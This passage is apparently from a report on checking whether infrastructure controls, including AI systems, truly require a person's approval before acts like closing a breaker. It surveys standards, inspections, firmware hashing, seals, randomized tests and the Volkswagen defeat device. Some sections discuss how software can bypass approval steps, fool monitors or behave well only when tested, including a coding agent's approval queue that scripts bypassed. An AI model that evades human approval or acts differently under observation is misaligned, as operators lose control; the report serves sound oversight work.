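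The standard calls for a manual means of shutting the valve, such as an emergency stop button, that doesn't depend on the safety controller. This resembles the nuclear rule on manual initiation and has the same limit. A more promising provision is that the valve should stay shut after the system closes it, until a reset. If a person has to press a reset button at the furnace, the critical operation of reopening the valve requires a human step. But the standard allows the owner to specify an automatic reset instead, or an exception to either provision.

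IEC 61511 uses the word "bypass" differently, to mean a temporary override that stops a safety function from acting. For example, a technician may bypass the furnace's pressure sensor before testing it so that the test doesn't shut the furnace down. While the bypass is on, a real loss of pressure might get no response. Under the standard, the owner may keep the furnace running during a bypass only if a hazard analysis shows that other measures, such as a worker watching a separate gauge, reduce the risk enough. The owner also needs written procedures for applying and clearing the bypass, a limit on how long it may last, and a way to make sure the operators know about it.

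The standard also restricts "forcing", the kind of override that lets a controller ignore a key switch.

In a functional safety audit, the auditor checks procedures and records to see whether the owner has a working system for managing safety and follows it. The auditor might find that a bypass meant for one shift had stayed on for six months. In a functional safety assessment, a team with at least one senior member from outside the project judges whether the safety functions provide the protection they should. Neither check has to establish whether software could trigger the reset.

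An owner could make them do so. If the specification for the furnace's safety system said that the fuel valve must not reopen until a person had pressed a hardwired button beside it, the human step would become part of a safety function. The standard's rules on testing, bypasses and changes would then apply to the button, and an assessor would have to check it. A key that only the plant's ordinary controller reads would probably get none of this protection, because IEC 61511 is mainly concerned with the safety system. (The OSHA lockout rule demands more than either, but only while someone is servicing the machine.)

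### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lists among its high-risk uses AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

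Article 14 requires that a person be able to do each of these things, but it doesn't require the system to wait for them to do so. An AI system that adjusted the pressure in a gas network all night, with an alert supervisor and a working stop button, could satisfy Article 14 without requesting approval for any adjustment.

The same article of the Act contains a stronger rule for AI systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. The user generally may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act does not require this kind of human consent before an AI system operates a breaker or valve.

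The infrastructure category is also narrower than it looks. The Act's preamble describes these safety components as systems that protect infrastructure, or people and property, but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. Its examples include systems that monitor water pressure. An AI system that decides when to connect a power station to the grid to get the best price may fall outside this description, even though it controls the breaker. The Act's formal definition also covers components whose failure would endanger people or property, so lawyers could argue either way. A conventional PLC program that closes the breaker on a fixed schedule isn't AI, so the Act doesn't cover it.

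For infrastructure, the maker checks its own quality system and technical documents against the Act and declares that the product complies. No outside body has to examine it. An owner that builds an AI system for its own plant may count as the maker and do this check itself. An inspector can ask for the technical documents, which should describe the measures for human oversight, but shouldn't treat the declaration as independent evidence.

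As adopted, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for the category that includes infrastructure. An inspector should check the date in the Act's current consolidated text before holding an owner or maker to Article 14.

### Advice that nobody has to follow

For AI, the December 2025 joint guidance from CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners comes closest to making a person necessary. It advises limiting active AI control without a human in the loop, and says that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in OT. The guidance is voluntary, so an owner who lets an AI system run a pumping station unattended breaks no law unless some other rule applies.

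Its suggestion to send data out of the control network to the AI system, without giving that system standing access back in, would help an inspector more than its wording on human oversight. If the owner enforces this with a device that physically carries data in only one direction, the AI system can recommend closing a breaker but has no path for sending the command. A person or another program must close it. The inspector can check the device by looking at the hardware, but must still rule out the possibility that another program closes the breaker.

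## Does the built plant match its drawings, and for how long?

An unrecorded modem won't appear on any drawing, so the inspector has to look for it in the plant. The physical inspection follows the same route as the design review, from the actuator back to every source of commands, but the inspector opens the cabinets along the way.

### Five checks, starting at the coil

The inspector starts at the generator breaker, with the control circuit switched off and the approved drawing in hand. The host's electrician handles the equipment, while the inspector chooses which terminal to check next. At the closing coil, they count the wires on each terminal. If the drawing shows one wire from the key contact and they find two, either the drawing omitted the second wire by mistake or that wire bypasses the key contact.

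They then follow the wire back to the key contact, disconnect it at one end and measure the resistance across the contact with the key unturned. A reading near zero means something else joins the two sides, such as a short jumper wire. This measurement would miss a relay across the contact if the relay was switched off, so they also count the wires on the key's terminals and follow any extra ones to their far ends. If the contact is the last one before the coil, all this might take an hour. If the key's wires run to a PLC instead, the inspector also has to check the program.

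The inspector next makes an inventory of devices. Almost every active device needs electricity, so tracing the power supply is a good way to find unlisted ones. The inspector identifies what each fuse and socket supplies, notes each device's model and serial number, and compares the list with the drawings, the purchase records and any CIP-010 baselines. An unlisted modem is often a small box with a power lead that nobody can explain. Tracing power works badly for components inside a finished product, such as a radio chip that draws its power from the circuit board. To find one, somebody has to take the product apart. Inspectors can dismantle one unit from a batch, but the units that stay in service may differ from it.

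The third check is to record network traffic, which can reveal machines that send messages to the plant controller but don't appear in the drawings. The recording should be passive, meaning that the inspector sends no messages, because an unexpected query can stall an old controller. A network switch can copy traffic to a spare port, but the host configures the switch and could leave some traffic out. A tap, a small device the inspector fits into the cable, copies everything that passes that point.

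Even a complete recording misses links that carry no traffic while it runs. If a forgotten computer sent close commands at random, once every 90 days on average, a two-week recording would have about a 14% chance of catching one. The recording should therefore include a start-up, a shutdown and a maintenance session. It will still miss signals on dedicated wires. Where messages are encrypted, it will show which machines are communicating but not what they send.

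To find radios and modems, the inspector carries a receiver and a directional antenna around the site, preferably with the staff's phones switched off, and tries to match every transmission to a listed device. This makes it fairly easy to find a cellular modem in regular contact with its network, but not one that transmits only once a month or that a setting has disabled. Cabinet doors have to be open because metal blocks weak signals. The inspector also has to check telephone sockets separately, since a modem on a landline doesn't transmit over the air.

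Last, the inspector checks the firmware, the software that a manufacturer builds into a device. The inspector reads a copy from the PLC's memory and compares it with a trusted reference copy. The usual shortcut is to compare hashes, short strings that a mathematical function derives from whole files. In Mittelsteadt's example, a common hash function turns the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis into 64 characters, and a small change to the text would produce a completely different string.

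The reference copy should come from the manufacturer rather than the host. Even then, a match can't reveal a function that the manufacturer included on purpose. The match may also be false, because altered firmware can return a stored copy of the original when the inspector reads it through the PLC. Reading the memory chip directly avoids this, though it usually means taking the PLC out of service. The owner's control program and its settings need the same comparison, because a PLC with genuine firmware can still run a program that ignores the key.

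### Instruments that both sides can trust

A host has good reason to worry about an inspector bringing a traffic recorder into the control room. The recorder may collect passwords and production data, and a rigged one could insert messages as well as copy them. If the host supplies the recorder instead, the inspector has to worry that it is rigged to omit one machine's traffic.

Random selection, a familiar idea in arms control, deals with much of this. The inspector brings ten identical recorders. The host picks three to keep and dismantle, then picks which of the remaining seven the inspector will use. If the inspector had bugged five of the ten, the host would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one of them among its three. If the inspector had bugged only one, the host would have a 30% chance of finding it, but that recorder would have only a 10% chance of being the one in use.

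Both sides then seal the chosen recorder and keep it in view. They can program it to report only agreed information, such as the addresses of machines that sent messages to the plant controller. The host can keep the recorder's memory afterwards.

The inspector also needs evidence that an instrument works. To test the firmware check, a colleague could toss a coin before each trial to decide whether to load a spare PLC with the reference firmware or a slightly altered version, without telling the person operating the instrument which was chosen. Someone who guessed would get all ten of ten trials right about once in a thousand attempts. The host can watch the whole procedure, which should make it harder to dismiss an unwelcome result later.

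### Modems on cranes, radios in inverters

Two public disputes about undocumented communication equipment show how much depends on tracing the device's connections after finding it.

The first concerns the large cranes that unload container ships, many of them made by ZPMC of Shanghai. In March 2024, Fortune (2024) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that a US congressional inquiry had found more than a dozen cellular modems on cranes, which outsiders could reach remotely. The inquiry's final report, a Republican-led study by two House committees, followed later that year. According to The Record, the committees wrote that US ports had not requested the modems, that the contracts did not include them, and that they were meant to collect data on how the equipment was used. The committees called this a "significant backdoor security vulnerability".

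ZPMC said its cranes "do not pose a cybersecurity risk to any port" and that the reports could mislead people without a proper review of the facts (Lin, 2024, *ZPMC-made cranes pose no cybersecurity threat, says company*). The American Association of Port Authorities said it knew of no security breach from the cranes. It cited sworn testimony by a Coast Guard rear admiral, John Vann, according to The Maritime Executive's *Ports Provide Context Refuting Overblown Reports of “Chinese Spy Cranes”* (2024).

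The committees and the ports could both be right, because a path can exist without anyone having misused it. The Record also notes that the committees did not specify exactly what the modems were. An inspector would need to know what each modem could reach. A modem wired to a data logger that could only read from the crane's controller was not a control path, but one that shared a network with the controller might have let someone move the hoist. Following the cable from each modem would probably have answered much of this.

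The committees also found that many contracts allowed critical components from other companies to go to ZPMC for installation. A component maker's documents describe its product as it left the factory, so an inspector would have to examine the component again on the finished crane.

The second dispute concerns inverters, which convert the direct current from solar panels into alternating current for the grid. Reuters reported on 14 May 2025, in a story republished by TechCentral, that US experts who dismantle grid equipment had found communication devices in some Chinese inverters that the product documents did not list. One source said experts had also found such devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. Utilities usually put firewalls between inverters and the internet, and the sources said the extra devices could let someone bypass them.

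The story depended on two unnamed people, who would not name the manufacturers or say how many devices they had found. Reuters could not determine how many inverters and batteries the experts had examined, so nobody could tell how common the problem was. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called the story "short on fact and long on innuendo" and asked for more detail and credible named sources.

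US Department of Energy laboratories inspected about 30 inverters and found two that differed from their official documents, according to a department report dated 20 January 2026. The department shared the report with some in the industry but did not publish it; Nichola Groom of Reuters saw it. The department judged both differences unintentional and harmless, and said it had "no definitive evidence" that anyone had deliberately added malicious wireless functions.

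This weakens the original story, but 30 is a small sample. Suppose the laboratories had picked the inverters at random and could not miss a hidden device. If one inverter in ten had one, the chance of finding none among 30 would be only 4%, so the result is good evidence against a problem that common. If one in a hundred had one, the chance would be 74%. A manufacturer targeting particular customers could also keep the devices out of most of its products.

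The harmless discrepancies are more useful to an inspector checking that the system needs a person to act. According to pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026), the department noted that "as built" documents often list only the communication features that someone has activated. A radio can therefore be switched off and missing from the documents without any bad intent. The radio survey won't detect it while it's off, and a settings change may turn it on. The department advised owners to check which protocols their devices support and disable those they don't need. It also recommended detailed firmware analysis as one way to manage the risk.

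pv magazine reports that a Danish trade group investigated a similar discovery of suspicious components in imported energy equipment and ruled out any link with the American reports. The equipment was not from the solar sector.

US policy has nevertheless become much stricter, mostly because of what the equipment could do. On 28 July 2026 the communications regulator (FCC, 2026) stopped authorising new foreign-produced inverters unless the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security clears them. The government bodies behind the decision argued that remote connections could let foreign firms switch inverters off, and that relying on foreign suppliers was itself a danger. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that a second determination in August extended the reasoning to wired connections such as Ethernet. An executive order that month, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure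 the United States Bulk-Power System* (Federal Register, 2026), mentions equipment that "might have digital backdoors".

For a necessity claim, it also makes sense to treat a documented Ethernet port like an undocumented radio, because either may carry a command that no person gave. The country of manufacture is a much poorer guide to this risk. The August determination exempts inverters that qualify for a US manufacturing tax credit, but an exempt inverter could still accept a remote command to connect to the grid.

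### How a correct finding goes out of date

Even if the inspector completes all five checks and finds no bypass path, Mittelsteadt warns that inspections "only offer certainty in the very short term", since the owner could change the software immediately afterwards. Routine work can also invalidate the result, even if the owner doesn't intend to cheat.

Software updates are the most common example. A manufacturer's update may replace the PLC's firmware, add a remote-control feature or return a setting to its default. If the default doesn't require operator approval, the update removes that step while the engineers believe they have only fixed a security flaw.

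Spare outputs make hardware changes quicker. An output card with 16 terminals may have only 11 in use, and each of the five spares can switch a small current. If an electrician runs a wire from a spare to the coil side of the key contact, that wire creates a bypass path, even if the program doesn't use the output yet. Someone at a desk can later edit the program to close the breaker. Each job may not look suspicious by itself, especially if different people do them months apart. An inspector can ask the owner to put a locked cover over the unused terminals or remove the spare wiring that leads towards the breaker.

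The vendor's technician may edit the program from another country through the maintenance link, and the host's own staff may learn of the edit only from a log. The August 2026 executive order allows agencies to consider remote access and update mechanisms when they decide which equipment it covers. It also lets the Secretary of Energy impose conditions on certain foreign equipment already in service, including requirements to isolate, monitor or disconnect it.

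A design change can make a safety review out of date, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. The airliner's MCAS software could tilt the stabiliser, the horizontal surface of the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. In its original safety assessment, Boeing gave the limit of this movement as 0.6 degrees. After flight tests, its engineers decided that MCAS needed to move the stabiliser further at low speed and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Faulty sensor readings later triggered MCAS repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

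MCAS used the same control path before and after the change, so an inspector who compared only the wiring would have seen no difference. A human approval step can be weakened in the same way. Suppose a rule lets software open a sluice gate by up to 5% but requires a person to approve anything more. If an engineer raises the software's limit to 50%, openings between 5% and 50% no longer need approval, even though the wiring and the approval button haven't changed. The inspector should therefore record the numerical limits that a finding depends on, and the owner should have to report any change to them.

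### Watching for changes between visits

Mittelsteadt proposes what he calls sustained verification, meaning tools that show whether a system has changed since its inspection. The simplest is the hash. At the end of the visit, the inspector computes a hash of the approved program and keeps it. On the next visit, the inspector hashes the program again, and any difference shows that somebody has altered it. Since nobody can turn the hash back into the program, the host's secrets stay fairly safe. (An inspector who already has copies of the manufacturer's firmware can still work out which version the host is running, and so perhaps which known flaws it has.)

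He also suggests a device that would hash the code at intervals and send the result to an observer, which could cut the time to discover a change from a year to an hour. He worries mainly that somebody might break the hash function, though he considers this extremely unlikely. A host could cheat more easily by giving the device a stored copy of the old program while the PLC runs a new one. The device must therefore read the memory from which the PLC runs.

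Frequent legitimate changes cause a different problem, because every security patch changes the hash, and the hash doesn't show whether the patch affected the human step. If the plant controller receives 20 updates a year, the inspector has to investigate 20 alarms or start to ignore them. Hashing only the part of the system that enforces the step, as Mittelsteadt suggests with his verification zones, helps. Putting that part in a small separate device that rarely needs an update helps even more.

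Mittelsteadt's other software proposal is obfuscation. The host would give the inspector a scrambled version of the code that still runs but nobody can understand, and the inspector would later compare it line by line with the version in use. He considers this less secure than hashing, and cites an estimate by DARPA, the US defence research agency, that the best current methods took about a day's work to crack.

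Some newer PLCs can help with the check through remote attestation. A security chip inside the PLC hashes each piece of firmware as it loads. The chip also holds a signing key that software outside the chip can't read. When the inspector sends a random number, the chip signs that number with the hashes and returns the result. Because the number is new each time, the host can't replay an earlier answer.

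The attestation chip usually measures software only as it loads, so it may not detect a later change in memory or an engineer's override of the key's input. Many PLCs already in service have no such chip. A host could also hide an unaltered PLC to answer the inspector's attestation requests while an altered one ran the breaker.

Seals can close that last gap by tying a particular PLC to a particular cabinet. A seal is a numbered fastening that nobody can open and close again without leaving a mark. The inspector photographs it so that a replacement with the same number can be recognized. A seal doesn't stop anyone from opening the cabinet, and it neither prevents nor reveals changes made to the program over the network.

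Seals suit the hardwired key contact well because bypassing it means opening an enclosure. They must cover the key's terminals, the coil's terminals and any point along the wire where someone could splice into it, and the inspector should check that the cabinet has no removable back. The parties also need a procedure for emergencies. If the breaker fails at night, the electrician must be free to break the seal, and the inspector should then examine the circuit before fitting a new one.

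Mittelsteadt's most ambitious proposal is to monitor a computer's electromagnetic emissions. Electronic devices give off faint radiation as they run code, and the pattern depends on the instructions. An inspector would install a sensor beside the approved system and train it on the normal patterns, and the sensor would then signal any new one. The emissions are consistent enough to reveal a change. The host would not have to reveal any code, because the emissions are too garbled for anyone to reconstruct a complex program from them.

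A PLC may suit this method better than the military drone Mittelsteadt has in mind, because it runs the same short program over and over. But a power station is full of stray electromagnetic fields, and he lists power-line interference and chip ageing among the unsolved problems. Skipping one condition in a program might also change the pattern very little.

Mittelsteadt cites DARPA-funded research in which such monitoring detected injected malware more than 99% of the time, and concludes that inspectors could detect violations "with certainty beyond a reasonable doubt". That seems too strong. Malware adds code, whereas removing a human step may involve deleting it, and a detection rate doesn't show how often the sensor raises false alarms. If it checked once an hour and gave a false alarm in 1% of checks, it would raise about 88 a year. His more modest suggestion, that an alarm should prompt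 a fresh inspection, is easier to defend, provided alarms are rare enough for someone to respond to each one.

### Removal time and the inspection interval

How often an inspector needs to return depends on how quickly the owner could remove the human step. If visits take place once a year and the owner starts work on the day the inspector leaves, the step is certain to remain only for as long as it takes to remove it. In the table, which uses illustrative times, the large valve had only a handwheel on the day of the visit, and the owner wants to fit a custom-made motor.

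| Change that removes the step | Removal time | Share of the year for which a clean visit guarantees the step | What the next visit would find if the owner had undone the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight edit to the PLC's program | 1 day | 0.3% | Probably nothing |
| Jumper across a sealed hardwired contact | 1 hour | About 0.01% | A broken seal |
| Motor on a large hand-operated valve | 60 days | 16% | Bolt holes, brackets and cable routes |

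An inspector therefore learns very little from a yearly visit about the step that depends on the program. The owner could delete the requirement for a person the night after one visit and restore it the night before the next, so the breaker could close without a person for almost the whole year. This could continue indefinitely if the owner could always predict the visits.

The inspector can be confident about the valve for two months, and visits every 60 days would leave the owner too little time to finish the work unseen. This assumes the owner hasn't already prepared. If the motor is in a storeroom and the cable already runs to the valve, the removal time may fall from 60 days to three. The inspector should therefore check the stores and recent purchase orders as well as the valve.

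The sealed contact is the quickest to remove, but it still gives better protection than the program because removing it leaves a mark. The seal can't guarantee that the step stayed in place all year, but it makes the step hard to remove secretly. That is enough if the penalty for a broken seal is serious, unless a single unauthorised closing would do irreparable harm.

Unannounced visits help when the owner needs time to restore the step that requires a person. If that step was missing for half the year, four visits at random times would have about a 94% chance of finding it missing at least once. Such visits can catch a motor that takes days to remove, but they may miss a deleted line of code, because an engineer could put it back while the inspector was signing in at the gate.

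## What do tests on the running plant prove?

A design review and a search of the cabinets can show that the breaker should stay open without the key. An inspector can also test this directly by having every source of close commands in the station send one while nobody turns the key.

### Asking for the operation and withholding the key

The operator runs the turbine up to speed and matches the generator to the grid, as in a normal start. Then, with the key unturned and the inspector watching the breaker, the plant controller sends its close command, the dispatch centre sends one, a technician on the vendor's link switches on the controller's output, and the controller starts the automatic synchroniser. These requests come one at a time.

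The inspector has to watch the breaker itself, because software draws the symbol on the operator's screen. A current sensor clamped around the wire to the closing coil shows whether a command got through, and the mechanical indicator on the breaker shows whether it moved. A pulse of current without movement still counts against the host, since the command passed the key and only a stuck mechanism stopped it.

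The breaker may also stay open for reasons unrelated to the key, such as a command from the dispatch centre that never arrived or a sync-check relay that blocked the closure. The inspector should repeat each request with the key turned, and count the trial without the key only if the breaker then closes. Four sources, three operating modes and three ways of withholding consent make 36 trials, or 72 with the repeats. At ten minutes each, they take 12 hours.

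*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes useful variants of the test for AI programs that write software and are supposed to wait for a person's approval before certain actions. Jarmak recommends following an action through to its actual effect, then rejecting it, letting the request time out, offering an old approval, and removing each component that the approval step depends on. A rejected action must fail on every path, not just the one where the person said no. Jarmak's own approval queue failed this audit because scripts could bypass the person when components were missing. The same tests suit a breaker, though one engineer's experience can't show how often plants fail this way.

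| Test | What the inspector arranges | What a closing would show | Where to run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | Nobody turns the key while each source asks | A bypass path | Live, with the generator matched to the grid |
| Refuse | The operator rejects the request, and other sources then ask again | A refusal blocks only one path | Live, under the same conditions |
| Time out | Nobody answers, and the inspector waits past the longest timer | The system treats silence as consent | Live, under the same conditions |
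| Reuse consent | After one key turn and one closing, the breaker opens and a source asks again | One turn authorises later closings | Breaker isolated from the grid |
| Disconnect the key | An electrician disconnects the key's wires or the card reader | The system treats a broken wire or reader as consent | Breaker isolated from the grid |
| Create faults | Real controllers run a simulated generator while the inspector crashes servers and cuts signals | A fault can replace the person | Test bench |

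The time-out test can reveal that the program waits 15 minutes for an answer and then proceeds without one. The designers may have added this feature so that a start could continue if the operator stepped away. An inspector who waited only ten minutes would miss it.

Disconnecting the key switch matters most when a PLC reads it. If the switch's contact opens when someone turns the key, a broken wire gives the PLC the same signal as a turned key. With a hardwired contact in series with the coil, a broken wire leaves the coil without current.

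### Which tests are safe on a live plant?

A test on a live plant is safe only when the operation would do no harm if the human step failed to stop it. Jarmak warns that letting a failed approval step change a working system "converts a test into an incident". If the generator already matches the grid, the worst result of a withholding test on its breaker is an ordinary connection to the grid that nobody approved. If it doesn't match, the same failure could wreck the shaft. Nobody should test on a live plant whether software can start a reactor or open a dam's flood gates by itself.

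For riskier variants, staff can open and padlock the disconnect switches on both sides of the breaker, so the breaker can open and close without connecting anything. The synchronising equipment will need artificial voltages, since it would otherwise detect no grid to match.

The inspector can also move the test to a bench. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect real controllers to a computer that simulates the turbine, the generator and the grid. The controllers receive realistic readings and send real commands, but a wrong command cannot damage anything, so the inspector can repeat a dangerous start hundreds of times. The bench has to include the key and its circuit, because a controller may send a close command that the key then blocks.

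A training simulator is easier to arrange, but it may only imitate the controllers' programs. Neither the simulator nor the bench includes the station's own wiring. If the contractor who added the synchroniser had never recorded its connection, a bench built from the drawings would pass the test even though the real breaker could close without the key.

### What 59 quiet tests are worth

If the breaker closes with the key unturned, and no broken part such as a welded contact explains it, the necessity claim is false. If it stays open, the inspector has learned only that the requests made that day did not close it. With the station's original wiring, direct commands from the plant controller and the dispatch centre would both have failed without the key, so an inspector who tried only those two would have missed the synchroniser.

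Repeating the test can put a number on what remains unknown. Suppose the operation would happen without a person on a fraction *p* of occasions. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent tests, on occasions chosen at random, is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 5%, the chance of 59 tests without a failure is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. A plant that fails at least 5% of the time would therefore get through all 59 less than one time in twenty, which is what statisticians mean by 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. Lower limits require many more tests:

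| Failure rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Tests needed, all without a failure |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Even after 59 perfect results, the failure rate could still be just under 5%. If the breaker closes 200 times a year, that rate would mean nearly ten closings a year without a person, whereas the necessity claim allows none.

The tests must also be independent and random, and bypass paths rarely open at random. Suppose a maintenance program can close the breaker without the key, but only between two and three o'clock on Sunday mornings. No number of tests on weekday afternoons will find it. Spreading 59 tests at random over the whole week would give the inspector about a 30% chance of catching it. Running all 59 in one afternoon would be little better than running one, since plant conditions would be nearly the same each time.

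These calculations also assume that the control system behaves the same during a test as in normal work. If the software can detect a test, 59 good results show only how it behaves during tests.

### Volkswagen and the laboratory test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. Regulators ran these tests in a laboratory, with the car on rollers and a driver following a fixed pattern of speeds. The software checked for signs of a test, including a steering wheel that hardly moved, and ran the pollution controls properly when it found them. On the road, it let the engine emit far more nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases.

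A small independent study exposed the difference. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned it from West Virginia University for about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). The team fitted three diesel cars with portable instruments that measured the exhaust during driving (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*). They drove five set routes in California, covering motorways, city streets and hilly country roads, and took one car on a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State.

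The report called the cars A, B and C. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two worst, A and B, as Volkswagens. On the set routes, car A emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and car B emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both passed in the California regulator's laboratory, at roughly half the limit or less. The laboratory test included a cold start, which normally raises emissions, while the road tests began with a warm engine. Starting temperature, the ordinary explanation for a difference, would therefore have made the laboratory results worse.

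The road results did not prove fraud by themselves. Car C, from another manufacturer, mostly met the limit but exceeded it about tenfold on the hilly route, and the researchers warned against generalising from three cars. But regulators could use the figures to demand an explanation from Volkswagen. After more than a year of unconvincing explanations, the company admitted in September 2015 that it had used software to cheat. It said the problem affected about 11 million cars worldwide, nearly half a million of them in the United States.

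The California laboratory ran its test two or three times on each Volkswagen and got similar results, and running it 59 times would not have helped. Road tests could also mislead if they covered too few conditions. Car B's emissions averaged six times the limit on the long trip but met it on flat stretches at a steady 120 kilometres an hour. An inspector who tests a breaker only during a routine start may be making the same mistake.

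It also mattered where the researchers measured emissions. Before the road tests, they had scanned each car's computer for fault codes and found none. The portable instruments measured the exhaust gas directly, so the car's software could not falsify the readings. At the power station, the equivalent is the sensor on the closing coil.

A control system may be able to recognise a test even more easily than a car can. The precautions that make a test safe, such as isolating a breaker, also make it easy to detect. The system can also detect unusually clean artificial voltages or a login from the inspector's account, and someone at the host can switch it to a compliant mode before the visit.

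One solution is to hide the tests among real starts. At each start, the inspector draws a random number by telephone a minute before the breaker is due to close. If the number selects that start for a test, the operator leaves the key alone for 20 minutes and then completes the start. Until the draw, nothing in the plant distinguishes a test from a normal start. Each delay loses up to 100 megawatt-hours of output from a 300-megawatt generator, which the host will notice but can probably accept. A station with 200 starts a year could complete 59 tests in that time by testing about three starts in ten.

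If the host kept the software in honest mode all year in case of a test, the breaker would need the key at every start, as the rule requires.

A system can perform differently in tests and in ordinary work even when nobody cheats. ICCT (2015) treated Volkswagen's software as an illegal extreme of a wider problem: manufacturers used legal loopholes to improve their test results without a similar improvement on the road. An owner might likewise set up a plant to pass a published withholding test but leave maintenance mode unchanged because the test doesn't cover it.

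### Strikes

Sometimes a plant loses people or software without any inspector arranging it. These events are hard to fake and last longer than a test, but nobody designed them to show what an inspector needs to know.

In February 2015, US refinery workers began their largest strike in 35 years. At a refinery near Toledo, Ohio, the union represented 320 workers, and BP, which ran the plant with Husky Energy, had about 278 other employees there, according to a Reuters story carried by MarineLink. According to the same story, most of a staff of nearly 300 were living at the refinery and sleeping on mattresses in rented trailers. The plant kept running with a little under half of its usual employees. It also normally had 300 to 1,000 contract workers on site, so 278 isn't a reliable count of the people it needed.

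BP is repeating the experiment at Whiting, Indiana, where it locked out about 800 refinery workers in March 2026 (Ramirez-Franco, 2026, *Inside the nearly 5-month labor lockout at an Indiana refinery*). They were still locked out on 23 November (Buganski, 2026, *Locked-out BP workers could owe thousands in unemployment benefits*). People's World's *Lockout at largest inland oil refinery continues* reports that BP brought in replacement workers and contractors to keep the plant producing full time. The World Socialist Web Site (2026) puts the normal workforce at around 3,000, half of them contractors. Both outlets side with the workers, so they had no reason to exaggerate how well BP was coping.

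These disputes show that the plants could produce without their usual crew, but not that they could run without people, because the owners put others in the important posts. Argus Media reported in 2015 that refiners train managers to fill in before a strike. An inspector should therefore be wary when a host cites a strike as proof of automation, and equally wary when a union cites its members' skill as proof that software can't operate the controls.

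Starting a plant may also require more people, or different ones, than keeping it running. The 2015 strike shut only one refinery, Tesoro's plant at Martinez, California, which was already under maintenance, according to Fortune's *Union says tentative deal reached to end U.S. refinery strike* (2015). A long-serving worker there believed that Tesoro did not restart it because the managers lacked the experience. Tesoro's spokeswoman replied that the managers supervised and trained the operators every day. Outsiders can't settle the dispute, but it is a reason to check starting and steady running separately.

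### Operators who slept at work

To keep its staff working during the Covid-19 pandemic, the New York Independent System Operator (NYISO), which runs the state's high-voltage grid, housed 37 volunteers in trailers at its two control centres. They stayed for eight weeks from 23 March 2020, according to NYISO's *Keeping the Lights on in Unprecedented Times* (2026). They were 31 grid operators, two managers, two maintenance staff and two caterers. One centre covered the day shift and the other the night shift. Daily Energy Insider's *In isolation, NYISO volunteers work to keep power running* reports that seven people were on duty at any moment, working 12-hour shifts.

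With offices closed, daytime demand fell to levels the operators had rarely seen, and they had to stop the voltage from rising too high. According to Northey and Iaconangelo (2020), NYISO planned to rely on staff at the local utilities, not software, to help run the grid if infection reached both control rooms.

NYISO housed its staff in trailers for two months, so it probably believed that it needed them, and going to that much trouble is better evidence of this belief than a statement to an inspector. But NYISO never tried running the grid without operators, and NERC's staffing rules would have required them anyway. The episode shows roughly how many people it takes to fill the posts around the clock, but not whether a particular breaker could have operated without them.

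### Switching by hand in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, intruders remotely opened breakers at three regional power companies in Ukraine and cut off power to about 225,000 customers, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems. The attack showed that those breakers could open without any action by the companies' own operators.

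The companies could no longer rely on their SCADA systems, so crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. SANS's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* reports that they restored all service within three to six hours. One company, Kyivoblenergo, lost 30 substations at about 3:30 p.m. and reconnected every customer before 7 p.m. If each crew could handle three substations in that time, the company needed about ten crews, plus people who knew where to send them.

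Sobczak and Behr (2016) report in *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* that the hardest-hit companies spent months in manual mode, much longer than the blackout lasted, because they could not trust their networks.

People were needed to close those breakers only while the software was out of use. Normally, the control centre could have closed them remotely. The recovery is therefore good evidence for an availability claim but not for a necessity claim.

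SANS also notes that power companies have often lost their SCADA systems without a blackout, because power keeps flowing until something changes the state of the grid. For the same reason, sending a station's staff home for a night and finding the generator still running in the morning would be a poor test. The breaker was already closed, so nothing that happened overnight required the key.

Ukraine's success may not carry over to other grids. E&E News reported that Ukraine's substations still had Soviet-era manual controls, and SANS warned that utilities more dependent on automation might be unable to restore large areas this way. Marty Edwards, who led ICS-CERT at the time, told E&E News that manual control is easier in one small region than across several states. If a host claims that its crews could take over by hand, an inspector should ask when they last did it and how many substations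 they reached.

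## Can records prove that a person acted?

A log may cover every closing of the breaker in a year, not just the ones an inspector arranged as tests. The hypothetical power station's log might list 200 closings with an operator's name beside each. But an entry such as "06:14, J. Ortiz, close approved" shows only that someone or something used Ortiz's account, so the log would not prove that a person acted 200 times, even if the host offered it as proof.

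Software can use a person's account in ordinary ways. A script may contain the password, or a session that someone opened on Monday may still be open for software to use on Thursday. Giving AI tools their own identities in the log doesn't help if a tool logs in with a person's account.

The host's administrators may also be able to edit the log. One defence is to chain the entries together with hashes. If *eᵢ* is the text of entry *i* and H is the hash function, the system stores

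*hᵢ* = H(*eᵢ*, *hᵢ₋₁*)

beside it. A change to a March entry then alters every later hash, so an inspector who copied down the latest hash in June would notice the edit. The chain preserves false entries just as well as true ones, though.

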